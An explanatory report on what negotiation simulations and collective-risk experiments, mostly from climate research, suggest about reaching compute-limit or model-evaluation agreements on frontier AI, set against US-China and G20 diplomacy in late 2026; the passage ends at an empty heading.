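# What negotiation simulations teach about reaching international agreements on frontier AI

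## What is a negotiation simulation, and which AI agreements might it inform?

A negotiation simulation is any staged bargaining that represents talks between states. Researchers use simulations because real talks provide poor data. Major treaties are few, each takes years, and nobody can repeat a conference with one rule changed. Economists, political scientists and arms control specialists have used simulations for decades to study climate change, nuclear weapons and trade. A smaller and newer group of studies deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

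### Four kinds of simulation

The word covers four rather different activities.

| Kind | What stays the same from run to run | What the researcher measures | What the players have at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid laboratory game | Payoffs, number of rounds, what players know and may say to each other | Contributions, agreements reached, promises broken | Real money, usually a modest sum that depends on play |
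| Role-play | The written brief for each side, often with a private scoring sheet | Whether the sides reach a deal, and on what terms | A grade, or pride |
| Tabletop exercise | The opening scenario and the timetable of new events | Decisions and the reasons people give for them, mostly as notes | Standing among colleagues |
| Computer agents | Rules, instructions and software | The same counts as in a laboratory game, over as many runs as the budget allows, and every message sent | Nothing: the payoff is a number in a program |

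In a paid laboratory game, the players, typically university students, sit at separate screens and choose from a short list of moves. The experimenter runs the same game with dozens of groups, changes one rule for half of them and compares the average results. Players are paid because people may say they would cooperate but act differently when cooperating costs them money. Of the four designs, this one is the best at showing that a rule caused a change in behaviour. It is also the furthest from diplomacy, since the players don't answer to a parliament or a general staff.

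Role-plays give up some of that control for realism. Each player receives a brief describing a country's interests, sometimes including a private minimum below which it should walk away. The players bargain in ordinary speech over several issues at once. Because they can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, a role-play can produce deals that its designer did not foresee.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which participants, often officials or experts, decide how their side responds to a scripted scenario. The facilitator introduces news during the exercise, such as an intelligence report that the other side has hidden a data centre, and the teams decide what to do. The participants may be the people who would handle such a crisis. But these exercises usually run only once or a few times, with no comparison group, so they show what some well-informed people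 did but not how often such people would do it.

Older computer agents follow fixed rules written by a programmer, such as "cooperate until the other side stops". Newer ones are language models, which receive a country's brief and negotiate in ordinary language. Runs are cheap and easy to repeat, but repeating a run with one model is more like questioning one person many times than questioning many people. How well any of the four kinds of simulation predicts what governments do is a separate question with its own evidence.

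### Three games behind the simulations

Most of these exercises, even the elaborate ones, rest on a few simple structures from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit their AI training, and each can keep the limit or secretly break it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

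| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking it in both cases, and the same is true for B. If both states reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the limit. Researchers call it defection when a party breaks an agreement, openly or in secret, or contributes less than it promised.

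Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose another round follows with probability *w*, and each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then never keeps the limit again. Keeping the limit throughout is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking it now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). With these payoffs, keeping the limit is at least as good whenever *w* is one half or more.

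That calculation depends on two conditions. First, the other side must notice the breach. Parties use verification, such as inspections, monitoring and data exchange, to check that others are keeping an agreement. Second, there must be a next round in which the punishment still hurts. Arms control specialists worry about breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement and races to gain a decisive lead before others can respond, because a successful breakout removes the later rounds.

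The second structure is the coordination game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the others to do so. The version below differs from the prisoner's dilemma above only in that a state that breaks the limit alone gets 2 instead of 5.

| Coordination game | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

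If A expects B to keep the limit, keeping it is now A's best reply (3 against 2). If A expects B to break it, A should break it as well (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from keeping the limit and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from breaking it, so A should keep the limit when *p* is above one half. Inspectors in a coordination game like this one mostly have to reassure parties that would rather comply, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they must catch a party that has a reason to cheat.

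The parties to a real dispute often disagree about which table describes it. In the first table, if a state racing ahead alone has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that leaves it with nothing, its expected payoff from breaking the limit alone falls from 5 to 5(1 − *q*). Once *q* exceeds 40%, that payoff is below 3 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, even though neither state has become more generous. A government that puts *q* at 5% and one that puts it at 50% will therefore disagree about how strict an agreement has to be, even if they want the same things.

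With more than two parties, researchers generally use the public goods game. Four players receive $10 each and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players, regardless of who contributed. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 40 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. Each player leaves with $16 if all four give everything, and with $10 if nobody gives anything. But if one player keeps the $10 while the other three give theirs, that player leaves with $22 and the contributors leave with $12. The game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group and adds a difficulty, because a player who withholds money to punish one free rider also punishes the contributors.

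Climate researchers often add a threshold beyond which a shared catastrophe happens. In those versions, the group must collect a fixed sum by the last round, or its members risk losing whatever they kept.

### Two kinds of agreement on frontier AI

The first kind of agreement is a compute limit. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the limit would be an agreed ceiling on how much is used for training. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. Training a large model takes an enormous number of them. At full speed, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. Laws already use such counts, though not to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that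 a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

A ceiling could apply to a single training run or to the total stock of chips a country may use for training. The proposals differ considerably in detail, but they all restrict an input to AI development, so nobody has to judge whether a given model is dangerous. A compute limit also differs from an export control, which one state can impose on another without its consent. The United States has been tightening its export controls on China while the two governments talk about AI safety.

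A model evaluation regime, the second kind, is an arrangement in which states or their agencies test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour by common rules and share or act on the results. The tests might check whether a model can break into a defended computer network or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. In the least demanding regimes, agencies compare testing methods but keep their results to themselves. In more demanding ones, they run the same tests and tell each other the scores, and in the most demanding, a bad score obliges a government to delay a model's release or restrict its use. States have to reveal little that they would want to hide in the least demanding regimes, but the most demanding ones need somebody to decide whose tests count and what happens to a company that fails them.

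### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to neither. They are holding talks, most of which began a few months ago, and the largest are between the United States and China. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, US officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related security incidents. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had just held a first round of talks on AI when the visit began.

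The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. It did produce two commitments, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the governments' own accounts of them. The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The second was a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government added in its account that AI "must be kept under human control".

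Lonergan notes that neither commitment comes with verification or enforcement, and that neither would slow AI development in either country. She classifies them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps rivals take to try to avoid misreading each other, rather than as arms control. That seems right based on the published terms, which are sparse. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

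One item on the agenda is close to a first step toward a model evaluation regime. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the remark, also notes that President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

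Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set up what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Neither government has published terms under either name. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but neither side has explained how that would work.

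In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both developments and Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

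Britain, which holds the 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, is seeking a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

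The third could grow into a model evaluation regime, and Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. None of the four mentions a ceiling on compute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham's government also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home.

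The compact's prospects depend heavily on the United States, which holds the G20 presidency until Britain takes over. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Britain has therefore set a modest first aim, consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). This Greek summary of Politico's reporting also describes disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

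## Does the threat of a shared catastrophe make negotiators cooperate?

In an ordinary public goods game, a group that cooperates badly earns less than it could have. Climate researchers tested whether people cooperate better when failure can also cost them most of what they have. The threat of this shared loss does increase cooperation in these games, but how much depends heavily on how precisely the players know what would trigger the loss.

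### The first collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the design in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and players could not discuss their choices. The group had to collect €120 by the end, or half of each player's money if all paid equally. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they had not paid in. Otherwise, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group, which they had known from the start.

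A player who pays an equal share in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. A purely selfish group should therefore pay only when the risk is 90%, and at 50% it neither gains nor loses on average by paying. Ten groups played at each risk level. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

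The players responded to the odds, but less than purely self-interested players would. Groups facing a 10% risk still collected roughly €70 on average, which was too little to protect them and left them poorer than if they had paid nothing. The result at 90% risk is more troubling, since half the groups failed even though success would have left every member far better off. Groups often fell short because they coordinated badly in the final rounds. When Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues added non-binding pledges to a version of the game in 2011, groups avoided the loss much more often.

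### What a known threshold changes

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg also let their players communicate. They started from a mathematical model of what self-interested players would do. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each group played once for real money after five practice rounds with changing partners. The instructions did not mention climate change.

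Every player had €31. Of this, €1 could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and €10 could buy up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. The remaining €20 served only to cover losses. The cheap chips represent ordinary cuts in emissions, and the expensive ones represent costly technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Each chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to all ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. With *Q* for the group's total, *a* for the player's cheap chips and *e* for the player's expensive ones, the payoff in euros is:

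31 + 0.05*Q* − 0.10*a* − 1.00*e* − 15 (the last term applies only if *Q* is below the threshold)

Without the last term, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns 50 cents to the group, of which the buyer gets 5. Each player leaves with €35 if all ten buy their cheap chips, and with €31 if nobody buys any. Expensive chips lose money even for the group, because each costs €1 and returns 50 cents in total.

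Now suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, or 15 per player. The group has 100 cheap chips, so it must also buy 50 expensive ones. One player expects the other nine to buy 15 each, for a total of 135.

| This player buys | Group total | This player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 15 chips (10 cheap, 5 expensive) | 150 | €32.50 |
| 14 chips (10 cheap, 4 expensive) | 149 | €18.45 |
| 10 chips (all cheap) | 145 | €22.25 |
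| None | 135 | €22.75 |

If the other nine players each buy 15 chips, a player who holds back a single chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. Even the best way of cheating, which is to buy nothing, leaves the player €9.75 worse off than cooperating, so the best reply is to buy 15 chips too. If nobody else buys any, a player with 20 chips can't reach 150 alone and should also buy none, which leaves everyone with €16. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes. The players all prefer the one in which everyone buys 15 chips, and they need only be confident that the others will aim for it too.

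The incentives change if the threshold is equally likely to be any number between 100 and 200. Each chip within that range lowers the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents added, an expensive chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group should buy all 200 chips, which removes the risk and leaves each player with €30. But a player who expects the other nine to do this can buy only the ten cheap chips, saving €10 and giving up €2 in expected value, for an expected payoff of €38. If all ten players reason this way, they buy 100 chips, which give no protection, and finish with €20 each. At that point even a cheap chip again costs more than it returns to its buyer. The only stable outcome is for nobody to buy anything, so the game is once more a prisoner's dilemma.

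### Uncertain damage and uncertain location

Barrett and Dannenberg compared four versions of the game, with ten groups playing each. Before buying chips, every player proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Where a quantity was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set it at the end, in front of the players.

| Version | Loss per player | Threshold (chips) | Average group total | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
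|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Uncertain impact | €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain location | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation. One explanation, from the model, is that a player in the known-threshold game could save at most €5.25 by cheating, so even the smallest loss the wheel could produce, €10, was enough to deter it. Both failures under certainty happened because a single player gave far less than pledged, so one unreliable member can make a group fail even when the threshold is known.

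When the threshold's location was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups did not reduce the risk. The other four lowered the probability of catastrophe to between 80% and 93%, but it still occurred in all four. The model had predicted that contributions would fall to zero, but they did not. Roughly a third of the players bought no chips, and slightly more than a third bought only their ten cheap chips.

The students do not seem to have misjudged the odds. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to guess the threshold, the average guesses were 151 and 153, very near the true midpoint. Most students were risk-averse, but the risk-averse ones bought no more chips than the others. The students' stated reasons fit the prisoner's dilemma better. When the threshold's location was uncertain, many said that they distrusted the rest of the group, that they wanted to maximise their own payoff, or that the chips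 they bought were cheap anyway.

When players knew the threshold, 83% of those who also knew the impact and 94% of those who didn't proposed a group total of exactly 150 during the talking stage. When the threshold was uncertain, only about a third proposed the 200 that would have made everyone safe. Some in this group explained that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to get others to contribute. Most players in this group then gave less than they had pledged.

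### How much uncertainty is too much?

A range of 100 to 200 chips is very wide, and the model implies that cooperation should recover once the range is narrow enough. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1. If the range is *R* chips wide, the chip returns 15/*R* euros by lowering the risk of catastrophe, plus the usual 5 cents. It therefore pays for itself when 15/*R* + 0.05 is at least 1, which means the range can be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. More generally, the maximum width is the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of the most expensive measure needed to avoid it.

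Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with three new ranges on either side of the line, again with ten groups of ten students for each range. The first and last rows below come from the 2012 experiment.

| Threshold | What an expensive chip returns to its buyer | Average group total | Outcome for the ten groups |
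|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the chip that reaches 150 | 150.9 | 8 safe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 certainly safe, 6 with a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | None safe |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | None safe |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | None safe, 1 with a 7% chance |

The drop between the second and third rows is remarkable because the two ranges look so similar. Most groups facing 140 to 160 fell well short, and the most generous one stopped at 139 chips. Groups facing 145 to 155 did well even though they had no obvious way to share the burden. Since 155 chips do not divide evenly among ten people, some players had to buy 16 and others 15, and they had no means of deciding who would buy more.

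This is strong evidence for the model's qualitative prediction, but the 15.8-chip figure is specific to this game. By the same formula, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would move the line to about 105 chips, and the whole range from 100 to 200 would become a coordination game. In theory, then, a group can tolerate more uncertainty when the catastrophe is worse or cheaper to avoid. None of the experiments varied the stakes this way. The students also lost pocket money, a sizeable amount but nothing they could not do without.

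According to the paper, scientists who study climate tipping points could help negotiators by narrowing the range, but probably not far enough or soon enough. In that case, governments would have to create the missing incentive themselves. The paper's example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it.

### "Gradual" and "dangerous" change

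An uncertain threshold might still be better than none. The comparison matters because negotiators choose whether to present a problem as gradual damage or as a threshold beyond which catastrophe strikes. The model predicts that nobody contributes, whether the threshold is uncertain or absent. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared the two by running their chip game with no catastrophe, so that each chip only paid its 5 cents to everyone.

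Groups bought an average of 49 chips without a threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. The difference between the first two is statistically significant, and it makes sense because players had more to lose with an uncertain threshold. Failing to cooperate cost each player €14 in that case (€16 instead of €30), compared with €4 without a threshold (€31 instead of €35).

Warnings of danger increased contributions by more than half, but the extra chips gave little protection against the loss. Only a quarter of players facing an uncertain threshold bought any expensive chips, and nine of the ten groups finished with no chance of avoiding the loss. In climate negotiations, warnings of catastrophe may likewise have led countries to cut emissions somewhat more than they otherwise would have, which reduces ordinary damage but leaves them far from safe.

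All of these chip games are limited as evidence about states, because the players were students with a few tens of euros at stake and identical resources, costs and losses. States have far more at stake, and their resources, costs and losses differ.

### When nobody knows the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not know the threshold, but they knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Real negotiators seldom know even the probabilities, a situation economists call ambiguity. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) make this point about ecosystems, where it is hard to warn people of a coming collapse because knowledge of the critical point is so vague.

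*On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* (Dannenberg et al., 2015) added proposals and pledges to Milinski's six-player game and varied what the players knew about the target. When they knew that it was €120, every group reached it. When they knew only that it lay between €0 and €240, with all values equally likely, group contributions fell to an average of about €101 and became more erratic. Ambiguity, where the players did not know the probabilities, harmed cooperation most. Groups coped better with uncertainty when their members made early, credible commitments.

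The six-player groups collected €101 on average, which looks much better than the collapse in the chip game, but part of the difference comes from the design. If the threshold may lie anywhere from €0 upwards, every euro reduces the risk, and a group that collects €101 has a 42% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the chip game, the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk at all, so a group that collected 77 had no chance. Players also behaved differently. The six-player groups gave roughly 84% of what groups with a known target gave, compared with 51% in the chip game. Playing ten rounds may have helped, because members could watch one another's contributions accumulate.

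### Can a warning restore cooperation?

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it, but by then negotiators would have spent years under wide uncertainty and perhaps fallen into bad habits. The 2014 chip game could not capture this because each group's range of possible thresholds stayed fixed throughout. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore gave players new information about the threshold halfway through the game.

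In the experiment, 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia played the ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Members of groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others started out knowing only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round 6, some of the groups with an uncertain threshold were unexpectedly told that the range had shrunk, either moderately or sharply. All groups made proposals and pledges at the start and again before round 6.

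| Version | Threshold in rounds 6 to 10 | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known throughout | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| Moderate warning | $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Sharp warning | $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The moderate warning did not improve the odds. After the sharp warning, groups contributed significantly more in the second half than groups with no warning, and about as much as groups that had known the target all along. So a late warning can get a group to contribute more after a poor start if it is precise enough. The improvement in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant with only ten groups per version, so it may not be real.

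Only two of the ten groups that received the sharp warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though this required just $22 per player. The groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. An extra $2 each would have removed a risk that averaged 39%. Hurlstone and colleagues take this as a sign that groups do not act on the precautionary principle even when precaution is cheap.

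The sharp warning and Barrett and Dannenberg's successful range have both been described as reducing uncertainty to "10%", but the two figures measure different things. The sharp warning's range of $108 to $132 extends 10% either side of its midpoint, while Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 145 to 155 chips extends only about 3%. In both studies the range must be narrow, but there is no common number for how narrow.

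Warnings may also reveal that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* examines this in a larger experiment by the same team, Hurlstone, White and Newell. They recruited 750 people online, aged 18 to 79, and put them in groups of five, with 40 tokens per person. Each of the six versions had 25 groups. In the two warning versions, groups spent five rounds believing that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, with a midpoint of 100. They then learned that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155, so they needed to collect about 50% more.

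Both warnings increased contributions sharply. All the groups with the more precise warning and about 90% of those with the less precise one collected at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of groups that had received no warning. But only 36% of groups with the more precise warning and 28% of those with the less precise one collected 150. Groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 tokens from the beginning did about as well, with 28% collecting 150.

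Part of the trouble was that five players could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had collected 55 by the halfway point had to give nearly the maximum in every remaining round. When options are already limited, a warning can come too late even for a group that believes it and wants to act on it.

The baseline groups in this experiment suggest that knowing the exact threshold helps much less when avoiding the catastrophe takes most of what people have. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached a known threshold of 150. An equal share of the higher threshold is 30 of a player's 40 tokens. A player who contributes that share in a successful group keeps 10 tokens, while a player who contributes nothing in a failed group keeps 4. At the lower threshold, the player in the successful group keeps 20. This result qualifies the earlier findings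 about known thresholds, though Barrett and Dannenberg had limited their own claim to cases where avoiding the catastrophe costs little relative to the loss. In their game, an equal share cost €6 against a loss of €15.

The evidence so far suggests that where information fails to make people cooperate, experiencing a smaller disaster may not work either. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes a behavioural experiment in which simulated climate disasters struck during play. Contributions rose after these events, but only briefly, and the groups were no more successful overall. The more cooperative players made up for the shortfalls, which benefited those who strategically held back.

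## Do negotiators keep their promises?

In most of the climate games, players announced what they would do beforehand, so researchers can compare their promises with their payments. Cooperation can fail because the parties don't agree on terms that would solve the problem, or because they agree and then defect. Players mostly kept their promises when it was in their own interest. When it wasn't, many gave less than they had promised, and public criticism from the other players changed that only a little.

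### Proposals, pledges and payments

In many threshold games, players make a non-binding proposal for the group and a non-binding individual pledge before they pay. Hurlstone and colleagues report that the three amounts generally match closely when players know the threshold, but when it is uncertain, pledges fall below proposals and payments fall below pledges.

In their own experiment, the gap between pledges and payments grew with uncertainty about the threshold. The amounts roughly matched in groups that knew the threshold and in groups that received the sharp warning, and the latter paid slightly more than they had pledged. In groups with a moderate warning or none, the amounts dropped at each step.

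When the threshold is known, a promise is easy to keep because breaking it hurts the person who breaks it, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-player chip game. When the game's range of possible thresholds was wide, players did better by holding back, and a pledge became what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that players lose nothing by sending or going back on. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (2020) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model in which countries promise to match one another's emission cuts. If countries can freely back out of the matching, the only stable outcome is the one they would have had without any promises.

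### Does reviewing the pledges help?

The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on promises of this kind. Each country sets its own emissions target, reports its progress and submits to a review by experts and other governments. This method, known as pledge and review, depends on publicity and peer pressure to make countries promise more and keep their promises.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such reviews work. They put 195 students into groups of five for a smaller version of their chip game, with the same prices and €0.05 return to every player. Each student had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer a catastrophe costing each player €20. Every chip above 50 lowered the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, so only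 a group that contributed all 100 chips was safe.

Above 50 chips, an expensive chip returned 45 cents to the player who gave it and €2.25 to the group, so this was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player could expect €24 if everyone gave everything and €14.50 if nobody gave anything.

The students chose a group target, pledged, and then contributed in two stages, seeing the first-stage contributions before making the second. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). Depending on the version, they did the grading either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. Everyone saw each player's average grade, but the grades did not affect earnings.

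Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when the review came before or after the contributions. Pledges also rose, but contributions rose much less. The largest increase in contributions was 19%, when the review came at the end, and it lowered the average probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. That increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.112), and the other two kinds of review had no reliable effect on contributions. With only nine or ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

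In Barrett and Dannenberg's regression estimates, a group target 13 chips higher went with pledges almost three chips higher per player. The higher pledges in turn added only about two chips to each player's contribution, a tenth of what each player had. About half of that increase arose because people who pledge more tend to give more, and half because they expected more from the others.

The 39 groups fared very differently, and the less successful ones fell short at every step.

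| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or better | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 75 or more |
| Less than even | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 51 to 74 |
| None | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 50 or fewer |

The six worst groups set their target about 15 chips too low for safety and pledged about 11 fewer than the target. They then contributed at least 24 fewer than they had pledged, so defection accounted for more of their shortfall than the low target did.

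All but one of the students who pledged little also gave little. Of those who pledged a lot, some gave a lot and others almost nothing. The students seem to have noticed that high pledges were unreliable. When they graded one another before anyone had contributed, higher pledges earned better grades. Halfway through, only contributions affected the grades. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. Students graded themselves more generously, averaging 2.4 in the final review against 3.6 from their peers (lower is better).

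One or two free riders were usually enough to make a group fail. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The most successful groups had 0.09 free riders on average, and the worst had 1.66. Besides giving little themselves, free riders led other players to cut their own second-stage contributions. Players could express disapproval by giving a bad grade, but the grade imposed no financial penalty.

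Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and recommend adding other measures to it rather than dropping it. Review was in some ways easier in their experiment than in the real world, because all the players could see exactly what the others had given. Countries state their Paris pledges in different units, such as total emissions or emissions relative to a forecast, which makes them hard to compare. But the students faced only four anonymous strangers, whereas governments face scrutiny from journalists and voters.

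Review can also let parties reject pledges, not only grade them. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2018) models talks in which each party proposes its own contribution and the parties then accept or reject the set as a whole, so a stingy pledge risks rejection and delay. In the model, when nobody knows how much delay the others will tolerate, each pledge partly reflects the other parties' interests, but it gives them unequal weight, so the set is still inefficient.

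### Rich players, poor players and delay

The students in the pledge-and-review game had equal resources, but countries don't, and inequality gives them something else to disagree about. *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports a ten-round threshold game in which groups of six had a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money if they missed a known target. To create inequality, the computer made the choices in the first three rounds. Three players contributed the maximum and became poor, while the other three contributed nothing and stayed rich.

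Unequal groups were less likely to reach the target. Rich players kept contributing much less than poor ones even after they could choose their own contributions. In another version, players announced before rounds 4 and 7 how much they meant to give by the end. These announcements were not binding but made success much more likely. Rich players used them to signal that they would make up the difference, and poor players trusted them enough to keep contributing.

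Inequality also affects whether groups agree and how quickly. Gosnell and Tavoni, in *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations*, a working paper for the Enel Foundation, describe a game in which an accepted demand was final, so nobody could break a promise and groups could fail only by not agreeing. The 336 participants, mostly recruited through the London School of Economics, played in groups of six that started with £100 between them. In most groups, two rich players had £30 each and four poor players had £10 each. In the rest, all six had equal shares.

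In each round, every player demanded to keep some percentage of their money. If the demands totalled £60 or less, the group had a deal and the players kept what they had demanded. The limit fell by £10 after every second round, to represent emission cuts that grow steeper the longer countries wait. A group with no deal after eight rounds kept only a tenth of its money. The agreement rates below are calculated from the published version, *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017).

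| When the group agreed | Most the group could keep | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | £60 | 35 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 | £50 | 10 |
| Rounds 5 and 6 | £40 | 6 |
| Rounds 7 and 8 | £30 | 2 |
| Never | £10 | 3 |

Only three of the 56 groups never agreed, but 18 others agreed late. Compared with the £60 that each group could have kept, the late groups lost at least £280 in total, while the three that never agreed lost £150. Delays cost more overall, although each failure to agree cost far more than a delay.

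All 11 equal groups had a deal by the end of the fourth round. Among the 14 unequal groups that played by the same rules, 11 had a deal by then and two never reached one. This difference was also just short of statistical significance (p = 0.101).

The rich players' opening demands seem to have mattered most for how quickly groups agreed. In groups that agreed within two rounds, an average of 1.7 of the two rich players opened by demanding no more than 60% of their money, compared with 0.9 in slower groups. The number of poor players who did so was about the same in both.

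However, poor players raised their demands by almost four percentage points for every rich player who had cooperated in the previous round, and rich players raised theirs by almost three points for every cooperative poor player. In some groups, the rich players, the poor players or both could first agree on a binding cap on their own demands. Gosnell and Tavoni concluded in the working paper that these side deals promoted cooperation, but they found no conclusive evidence of this in the published version.

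### "I will if you will"

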